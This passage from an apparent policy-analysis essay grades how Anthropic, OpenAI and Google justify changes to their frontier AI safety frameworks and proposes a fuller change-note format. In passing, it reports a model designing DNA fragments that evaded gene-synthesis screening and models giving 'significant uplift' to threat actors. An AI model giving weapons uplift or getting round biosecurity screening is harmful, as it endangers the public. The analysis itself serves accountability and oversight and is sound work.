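| Tighter | 13 | 6 (46%) | 7 (54%) | 0 |
| Looser | 12 | 1 (8%) | 9 (75%) | 2 (17%) |
| No effect on requirements | 10 | 7 (70%) | 3 (30%) | 0 |
| Mixed or unclear | 12 | 7 (58%) | 5 (42%) | 0 |

Companies explained changes to their threat models more often than changes to procedure, but they described no evidence for any of the 17 threat-model changes. A company learns whether its testing schedule works just by following it. Evidence about attackers is harder to collect, and some of it is too dangerous to publish. These difficulties don't excuse every omission. Anthropic could have said roughly how many employees it excluded from its security standard in version 2.2 without helping anyone steal a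 model.

The companies gave a reason for 11 of the 12 changes that loosened a requirement, compared with 7 of the 13 that tightened one. The first figure covers only loosening that the companies logged. The earlier comparisons of old and new texts found at least five weaker commitments that OpenAI's log omits and four that Google's does not describe. If those nine are included, the companies gave reasons in their logs for 11 of 21 changes that loosened a requirement, or 52%, about the same share as for those that tightened one.

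### Entries that hardly need a reason

Of the 21 entries without a reason, 11 are unlikely to draw objections because they concern procedure and either tighten a requirement or don't affect one. The three from Anthropic's version 3.2 are typical. They let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports, let it approve the reviewers, and require Anthropic to brief it regularly.

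The other ten matter more. Five concern the threat model, including Google's decision to merge misalignment with AI research. The remaining five concern procedure, and for some of these Anthropic barely describes the change, let alone justifies it. Anthropic says version 3.3 "refines our approach to off-cycle updates regarding the risks of individual models" and version 3.1 addresses "how we use internal feedback on Risk Reports". Readers can't tell from either phrase whether Anthropic now has to do more or less.

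Readers can see what changed in versions 2.2 and 3.1 to 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy from the redlines the company publishes. Anthropic lists none for 2.0 or 3.0, the policy's two largest revisions.

Google's entry about "more detail" on risk management shows the weakness of coding from the log alone. The entry counts here as having no effect on requirements, although it covers most of the changes that Google didn't describe.

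### Four hard cases

Anthropic's remark that frequent testing under its three-month schedule had crowded out better testing is graded "evidence described", because Anthropic reports an experience but cites no record of it. On its updates page, Anthropic adds that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as having it reason step by step or keeping the best of several answers, and that an internal Capability Report disclosed these gaps. Outsiders can't read that report, so including the page wouldn't change the grade.

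In version 3.4, Anthropic wrote that its threshold for automated AI research "has proven difficult to operationalize". Anthropic also learned this from experience, and it explains why the company kept rewording the threshold. But it doesn't support the new rule that steady progress falls below the threshold, so the entry stays at "reason only".

In its fourth entry, OpenAI says it updated its Tracked Categories "accordingly", referring to the five criteria in the previous entry. OpenAI gives no other reason in the log for dropping persuasion. The entry counts as "reason only", though a stricter coder could fairly choose "no reason" because OpenAI doesn't say which criterion persuasion failed.

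Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to disclose, at a high level, when it redacts the public version of a Risk Report. Anthropic adds that its previous report already met this standard. Readers can check that claim, which is unusual for a log entry. The claim shows that the new rule requires nothing extra, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic adopted the rule, so the entry's grade is "no reason".

Coding such cases differently would change the totals but not the overall pattern. Four entries contain factual statements that a generous coder might accept as evidence: OpenAI's second, two from Anthropic's version 2.0 (on predefined tests and on security), and the research threshold in 3.4. Moving all four to "evidence described" would bring that category to 6 of 47 entries, or 13%. Nine entries give only a purpose. If a purpose didn't count as a reason, the share of entries with no reason would rise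 from 45% to 64%. No entry reaches "evidence traceable" under either approach.

### Every entry

The table marks the nine entries that give only a purpose. Readers who disagree with a grade can change it and redo the totals.

| Log | Entry | Kind | Effect | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI 2 | 1. How capabilities, risks and safeguards relate | Threat model | None | No reason |
| | 2. High and Critical defined, lower levels removed | Threat model | None | Reason only |
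| | 3. Five criteria for tracking | Threat model | Unclear | No reason |
| | 4. Tracked Categories updated | Threat model | Looser | Reason only |
| | 5. Research Categories added | Threat model | Tighter | Reason only |
| | 6. Detail on drawing out capabilities | Procedure | Tighter | Reason only (purpose) |
| | 7. Safeguard guidelines for each risk | Procedure | None | Reason only (purpose) |
| | 8. Capabilities and Safeguards Reports | Procedure | Tighter | Reason only (purpose) |
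| | 9. New way to assess safeguards | Procedure | Mixed | Reason only |
| | 10. Safety drills given lower priority | Procedure | Looser | Reason only |
| | 11. Focus on marginal risk | Procedure | Unclear | No reason |
| | 12. Governance process | Procedure | None | No reason |
| Anthropic 2.0 | "ASL" redefined | Procedure | None | Reason only (purpose) |
| | Self-copying threshold becomes a checkpoint | Threat model | Looser | Reason only |
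| | AI research threshold added | Threat model | Tighter | Reason only |
| | Predefined tests replaced | Procedure | Mixed | Reason only |
| | Longer testing interval | Procedure | Looser | Evidence described |
| | Less prescriptive testing methods | Procedure | Looser | Evidence described |
| | Safeguards defined by outcome | Procedure | Looser | Reason only (purpose) |
| | Attackers in the security standards | Threat model | Looser | Reason only |
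| | Rules for trusted users | Procedure | Looser | No reason |
| | Capability and Safeguards Reports | Procedure | Tighter | Reason only |
| | Internal and external accountability | Procedure | Tighter | No reason |
| Anthropic 2.1 | New and split thresholds | Threat model | Tighter | Reason only (purpose) |
| | Commitment to reconsider thresholds | Procedure | Mixed | Reason only |
| Anthropic 2.2 | Insiders excluded | Threat model | Looser | Reason only |
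| Anthropic 3.0 | Full rewrite | Threat model | Unclear | No reason |
| Anthropic 3.1 | AI research threshold reworded | Threat model | Unclear | Reason only (purpose) |
| | Internal feedback on Risk Reports | Procedure | Unclear | No reason |
| | Freedom to pause in other cases | Procedure | None | No reason |
| Anthropic 3.2 | Trust may request outside review | Procedure | Tighter | No reason |
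| | Trust may approve reviewers | Procedure | Tighter | No reason |
| | Regular briefings for the Trust | Procedure | Tighter | No reason |
| Anthropic 3.3 | Novel weapons threshold reworded | Threat model | Unclear | Reason only (purpose) |
| | Off-cycle risk updates | Procedure | Unclear | No reason |
| | Terminology | Procedure | None | No reason |
| Anthropic 3.4 | AI research threshold reworded | Threat model | Looser | Reason only |
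| | Fewer staff see unredacted reports | Procedure | Looser | Reason only |
| | Reports may stop 30 days before publication | Procedure | Looser | Reason only |
| | Redactions disclosed | Procedure | Tighter | No reason |
| | Several reviewers may share a review | Procedure | Unclear | No reason |
| Google 3.1 | Tracked Capability Levels for weapons | Threat model | Tighter | No reason |
| | Misalignment merged with AI research | Threat model | Unclear | No reason |
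| | Security Level 2+ | Threat model | Tighter | Reason only (purpose) |
| | Detail on risk management | Procedure | None | No reason |
| | Description of governance | Procedure | None | No reason |
| | Glossary | Procedure | None | No reason |

### When other explanations count

Counting only the reasons in change logs is a little unfair to companies that explain their changes elsewhere. A second count of the 17 threat-model entries also includes reasons given in the frameworks' own text, the companies' posts, and Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, which raises five of the grades.

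| Entry | Log only | All explanations | What raised it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, how risks relate | No reason | Reason only | The introduction credits a year of research and experience |
| OpenAI, five criteria | No reason | Reason only | The same passage, and a footnote crediting Meta's framework |
| Anthropic 3.0, rewrite | No reason | Evidence described | The linked post describes an ambiguous laboratory trial |
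| Anthropic 3.1, research threshold | Reason only | Evidence described | The updates page reports readers' comments on the wording |
| Google, Tracked Capability Levels | No reason | Reason only | A section added to an older post |

Counting what the companies publish outside their logs reduces the number of entries with no reason from five to one. The remaining one is Google's merger of misalignment with AI research. The number with only a reason rises from 12 to 14, and two entries now describe evidence. Most of this additional material is therefore reasoning rather than evidence.

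None of the 17 becomes fully traceable. The closest is Anthropic's reworded threshold for novel weapons, which stays at "reason only" because readers can't trace the main premise in the system card.

OpenAI also came close to giving traceable evidence for a procedural entry, the seventh, on safeguards for each risk. In the introduction to version 2, it wrote that its evaluations had so far shown that even its most advanced models without safeguards weren't capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity. It expected this to change soon, which is a good reason to plan safeguards. Six pages later, in a box on another subject, it linked to the system cards for o1 and Operator, which report such evaluations. The evidence would have been traceable if OpenAI had put those links next to the claim.

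Anthropic similarly left evidence it had already published out of a change note on its updates page. In an entry from February 10, 2026, it confirmed that it was finding it "increasingly difficult" to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later, it dropped the threshold without mentioning this difficulty in the log. Citing the system cards for Opus 4.5 and 4.6, where it had already discussed the problem, would have given readers evidence for the change and a reason to ask about its timing.

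Anyone grading a change has to read both the updates page and the log, because the page sometimes repeats the log or leaves out part of it. The page repeats the log's entry for version 3.2 almost word for word, and for version 3.4 it leaves out the argument about steady progress. For version 3.1, it describes two updates where the log lists three, omitting the one on internal feedback unless that was among the "smaller edits for style and clarity". In the same post, Anthropic promised to record all further changes both on the page and in the log.

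Google's posts fill some gaps in its log for the older versions. In February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced version 2.0 with a list of key updates and explained that, since the first version, it had worked with outside experts and used the framework to evaluate models such as Gemini 2.0. In the September post on version 3.0, Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that it had sharpened its definitions of critical levels to identify the threats that need the strictest governance. Google gave reasons in both posts, but it didn't say what it had learned from the experts or from evaluating Gemini that led to a particular edit.

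### Other developers and outside assessments

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published frameworks, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA, but gives version numbers only for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The 47 entries come from these three companies, so they can't show how the other nine handle changes. They are also weak evidence of OpenAI's and Google's habits, because they include only one log from OpenAI and one informative log from Google.

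The other frameworks affect these logs because companies borrow from each other. Besides crediting Meta, OpenAI noted that its new Capabilities and Safeguards Reports parallel those in Anthropic's policy, and linked to the policy. Readers can trace where the idea came from, but a precedent is weak evidence that a change works unless the first company reports how it turned out. In its own log, Anthropic had written only that it expected the reports to give decision makers a more complete picture.

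Williams and Freund worried that other companies would copy only the weaker parts of Anthropic's version 3.0. They also note that its Risk Reports and Roadmaps still rely largely on self-reporting.

Outside reviewers have mostly assessed the policies themselves, and their verdicts don't match the evidence grades. Stein-Perlman, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called version 2 "clearly better" than the beta but also underspecified and "totally inadequate", especially for misalignment. OpenAI gave reasons for two thirds of the entries in that version's change log. The review of *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* was more favorable, although Google gave a reason for only one entry in six. Google's changes may well be better, but readers would have to ask the company whether it had evidence for them.

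## Writing a change note that outsiders can check

None of the 47 logged changes comes with a source that readers can consult. Companies could fix much of this without new research, because the people who approved each change presumably had reasons. A full entry would record those reasons in seven fields.

| Field | What the company writes | Why readers need it |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | The old and new text with their footnotes, and a case that would change sides | To see whether the threshold became easier or harder to reach |
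| Assumption | The claim about the world that the company no longer believes, or a statement that only its priorities changed | To know what kind of evidence would support the change |
| Evidence | Each source, with its date | To check the source, and whether it existed before the decision |
| Confidence | How sure the authors are, and their main doubt | To tell a guess from a measured result |
| Approval | Who proposed and approved the change, when, and any dissent | To know who is answerable and when they decided |
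| Effect | Where each current model falls under both wordings | To see whether a model was about to cross the old line |
| Reversal | A finding that would make the company change back | To hold the company to its reasoning later |

The first field takes almost no effort to fill in, and Anthropic already does so elsewhere. In the log for its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic recorded on July 10, 2026 that it had planned to update Claude's public constitution within 90 days of relevant internal updates. It now promises to do so within 90 days of deploying a model trained on the new text. Anthropic says it "clarified the language", and readers can judge that label here because the entry gives both versions.

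The effect field takes the most work to fill in because someone has to assess each current model twice. It is also the best way to address the suspicion that a company moved a threshold to keep a model below it.

### What US agencies have to explain

US federal agencies already have a similar duty. Pierce (2026) writes in *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making* that courts have applied it for over a century and that the Supreme Court announced a demanding version in *State Farm* (1983). An agency must examine the relevant data and show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made".

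In *State Farm*, the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's decision to drop its requirement that carmakers fit airbags or automatic seatbelts. The agency expected most carmakers to choose automatic belts that people could detach, and it doubted that these would do much good. The Court found this explanation inadequate. The agency had ignored the difference between a detachable automatic belt, which keeps working until someone disconnects it, and a manual belt, which people have to fasten on every trip. It also hadn't explained why it didn't require belts that people couldn't detach.

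A company's change note can have the same gap. When Anthropic rewrote its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in version 3.3, it could have kept the old test and added the new one, so that a model meeting either would cross the threshold. Anthropic doesn't explain in the log why it replaced the old test instead, though an agency would probably have had to explain such a choice.

*FCC v. Fox* (2009) concerned the Federal Communications Commission's decision to start treating isolated swear words on television as indecent. The U.S. Supreme Court held that an agency must ordinarily show that it knows it is changing its position and have good reasons for the change. The agency doesn't have to prove the new policy is better than the old one, but it may have to explain more if the change conflicts with its earlier factual findings or if people have relied on the old policy.

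That scale makes sense for companies too. Most changes need an acknowledgment and a reason. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite needed more, because people outside the company had relied on its promise to pause. Version 3.3 arguably did too, because it no longer counts speeding up experts' existing work. A company that calls a substantive change a "clarification" fails even the easier part of the *Fox* test, because it hasn't acknowledged that its position changed.

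### What safety engineers do when an assumption fails

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers write them for systems such as railways, nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. They divide the main claim into smaller ones and list the evidence and assumptions behind each.

The assumption, effect and reversal fields in a change note show which claims need to be reconsidered if an assumption turns out to be wrong. Suppose the safety case for a railway bridge assumes that no train will put more than 20 tons on an axle. If the operator buys heavier trains, engineers have to reconsider every claim about the bridge's strength that uses that figure, but not the claims about flooding. Similarly, if scarce expertise turned out not to be the main barrier to novel weapons, Anthropic would have to reconsider its new threshold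 and every finding that a model falls below it, but not its separate threshold for attackers with basic training.

In the change log for version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic wrote that its processes for evaluating models and safeguards were "inspired by safety case methodologies". But it hasn't used those methodologies to set out any of its threshold changes.

Safety cases can become a formality. In 2009, a British inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave examined the safety case for the Nimrod, a military aircraft that had caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan. It found that the people who wrote the safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because they assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. A company could likewise fill in all seven fields after it had decided what to do.

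### Where the comparisons break down

The first problem with the legal comparison is that a company chooses its own purpose and can change it along with the threshold. Bolinder (2026) points out that before a court can ask whether an agency acted arbitrarily, it has to find the statute that gave the agency its authority and decide how far that authority extends. The statute also states what the agency is supposed to achieve. When Anthropic writes that its new wording better tracks "the threat model of concern", no outside text determines which threats should concern it.

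A court can strike down a poorly explained agency rule and send it back to the agency, but a company's change stands however poorly it is explained. Courts also judge a rule by the reasons the agency gave at the time and reject any that its lawyers add later, even if they are better. A company can keep adding reasons after it makes a change, so readers should note the date of each.

In many industries, a regulator has to accept a safety case before the system can operate. But AI companies write the argument, choose the acceptable level of risk and decide whether they have met it themselves. They also know less about their risks than bridge engineers do, because there is no record of past failures from which to estimate how often AI would help someone build a novel weapon, and because attackers adapt to defenses.

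These differences affect who checks an explanation but not what a good one contains. If nobody can force a company to redo its explanation, readers have more need for a change note they can check themselves.

### Secrecy, burden and judgment

The most serious objection is that evidence about biology or security may help attackers. Other teams would learn where to concentrate from a study showing exactly where expert teams fail. Dangerous biology is also hard to separate from useful biology. In a post on safeguards for its Fable 5 model, Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed from toxic components of snake venom. It also warns that sophisticated attackers can disguise dangerous work as ordinary research.

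This is a good reason to withhold some evidence, but it hardly applies to the wording, the approval or the effect on current models. A company can also say that evidence exists without revealing it, for instance by writing that it relied on a laboratory study completed in March and showed the study to a named reviewer. Anthropic already publishes more sensitive results than that. It reported in the Claude Opus 4.8 system card that the model had designed DNA fragments that got past gene-synthesis screening for seven of ten pathogens.

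Some of the relevant evidence is already public. The post on Fable 5 cites the 2026 threat assessment in which the US intelligence community concluded that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programs. That supports planning for well-resourced attackers, but it doesn't show what is stopping them.

Companies also have commercial secrets to protect. Secrecy is the biggest problem for thresholds on automated AI research, because competitors would like to know how fast a company's research is moving. But saying that no current model meets either the old or the new wording reveals very little. If the case for a change depends on a secret number, the company can show the number to reviewers or accept that outsiders will find the change less convincing.

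Long notes might also discourage companies from updating their policies. Legal scholars have made a similar complaint about federal agencies, which may leave outdated rules in place because replacing them takes so much justification. If a company put off a useful change to avoid the paperwork, people would be less safe.

The notes don't have to be long. Anthropic described the new weapons threshold in version 3.3 in 16 words. Six weeks later, it explained the new AI research threshold in version 3.4 in about 110 words, including the case that the new wording excludes. On its updates page, Anthropic gave the same reason for both changes, "to better track the threat model of concern". That reason doesn't explain much about either change, because it fits two unrelated thresholds equally well.

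Only changes to the threat model need all seven fields, and one line is enough for most other edits. Anthropic logged nine threat model changes between October 2024 and July 2026, or about one every two or three months. If a company needs to tighten a rule urgently, it could publish the new text at once and complete the entry within 30 days, which is California's deadline for a justification.

Some extra effort may even be useful when a company loosens a rule. In his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz accepts that companies must sometimes loosen their rules, because otherwise they could never adopt strict ones. But he thinks changing a rule should be much harder than it is, especially in response to a pending event.

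The last objection is that much of a threshold rests on judgment. No experiment can show exactly where to set one, and a company that had to prove every change might never make any. Courts face the same difficulty when they review agency decisions. As Bolinder notes, judges aren't supposed to substitute their own judgment for an agency's, even if its decision seems unwise, as long as the agency has explained the decision and connected it to the purpose of the statute. Asking a company for its reasons likewise leaves the decision with the company.

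A company can also let others examine a judgment by saying how many experts it asked, how much they disagreed and what they expected to happen. It shouldn't offer uncertainty as the whole explanation, which the Court refused to accept in *State Farm*.

Mowshowitz expects companies to rewrite or work around a threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed it even if it technically hasn't. If he is right, the company's judgment matters more than the written threshold, and a log that covers only the wording omits that judgment.

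### Showing the full record to reviewers

A company can publish a summary and give outside reviewers the full record. Under its policy, Anthropic gives reviewers of a Risk Report a nearly unredacted version and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. The reviewers must have no financial interest in the company. They must also assess the public version's redactions, including whether any hidden material bears on their disagreements with the report. This requirement is especially useful because readers can learn that a missing passage matters without learning what it contains.

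The procedure covers Risk Reports, not policy changes, but Anthropic could extend it to threat model changes by adding a sentence to its rule on policy updates. Anthropic would also have to use the procedure. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to demand an outside review of the August 2026 report.

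METR's paired reviews of the February 2026 Risk Report, one of the original and one of the planned revision, are a good model for judging a document that is about to change. METR (2026) added an appendix on how the two reviews differed and promised another update if Anthropic's final text changed METR's opinion. In METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the reviewers objected to Anthropic's argument, which they thought overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. They had no complaint about how Anthropic presented the available evidence, so readers who couldn't see the private material learned that the weakness was in the reasoning.

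If no suitable reviewer is available, a company can at least publish a cryptographic hash of the full document, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters the text. If the company later releases the document, readers can use the hash to check that it hasn't rewritten its reasons, but the hash can't show that the reasons were good. This works best for evidence that is dangerous only for a while, such as a security flaw the company is still fixing. In such cases, the company can also set a date for publication.

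### The entry for version 3.3, rewritten

The table puts Anthropic's entry on the novel weapons threshold into the full format. "Not published" means Anthropic gives nothing for that field in the log, on its updates page or in the Opus 4.8 system card. A real entry would quote both wordings in full.

| Field | Version 3.3, effective May 26, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Old wording | A model that can "significantly help threat actors", such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, to make and deploy weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 |
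| New wording | A model that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to novel weapons, where the harm could match or exceed that of COVID-19. A well-resourced team could use it in place of one of perhaps hundreds of leading specialists. The comparison is with the best AI models of 2023. |
| Case that changes sides | Not published |
| Assumption that changed | Not published. The new text assumes that scarce expertise is the main barrier, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it used to think otherwise. |
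| Evidence and date | Not published |
| Confidence | Not published for the new definition. Anthropic says it is uncertain how much models may speed up attackers who already have the expertise. |
| Approval | The policy requires the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer to propose changes and the board to approve them, in consultation with the Trust. The date of approval and any dissent are not published. |
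| Effect on models already assessed | Anthropic believes its arguments for placing past models below the old threshold also place them below the new one. Whether a model could cross the old threshold but not the new one is not published. |
| What would reverse it | Not published |

Anthropic may be able to cite more evidence than it did. The February 2026 Risk Report, published three months before the change, has a section on novel chemical and biological weapons. If that section gives Anthropic's grounds for thinking that expertise is the main barrier, a link and a page number would fill in the evidence field. The threat assessment mentioned in the Fable 5 post might support the choice of a well-resourced team, if it came out before Anthropic made that choice.

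The missing case has already caused confusion. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Mowshowitz called the new threshold strictly harder to pass and the word "clarification" a poor description of the change. He was right about the word, but "strictly harder" was not quite right, because the new wording also covers weapons no worse than COVID-19, which the old wording left out. Anthropic could have prevented the mistake by naming one case on each side.

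The gap in the effect field became more important in August. The Next Web reported that, according to the new Risk Report, Anthropic's models may give significant uplift to relevant threat actors but do not meet the new threshold. "Significant uplift" is close to the old test of whether a model could "significantly help" such people, though the models may still not have met the old requirement on damage. Anthropic could settle this by adding a dated line to the entry stating whether its current models meet the old threshold.

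Neither that line nor the date of the board's approval would help anyone build a weapon. The reversal field needs more thought, but Anthropic could base it on the longer studies of laboratory skills it already supports. It could promise to reconsider the threshold if those studies found that well-funded teams fail in the laboratory even with a leading specialist advising them.
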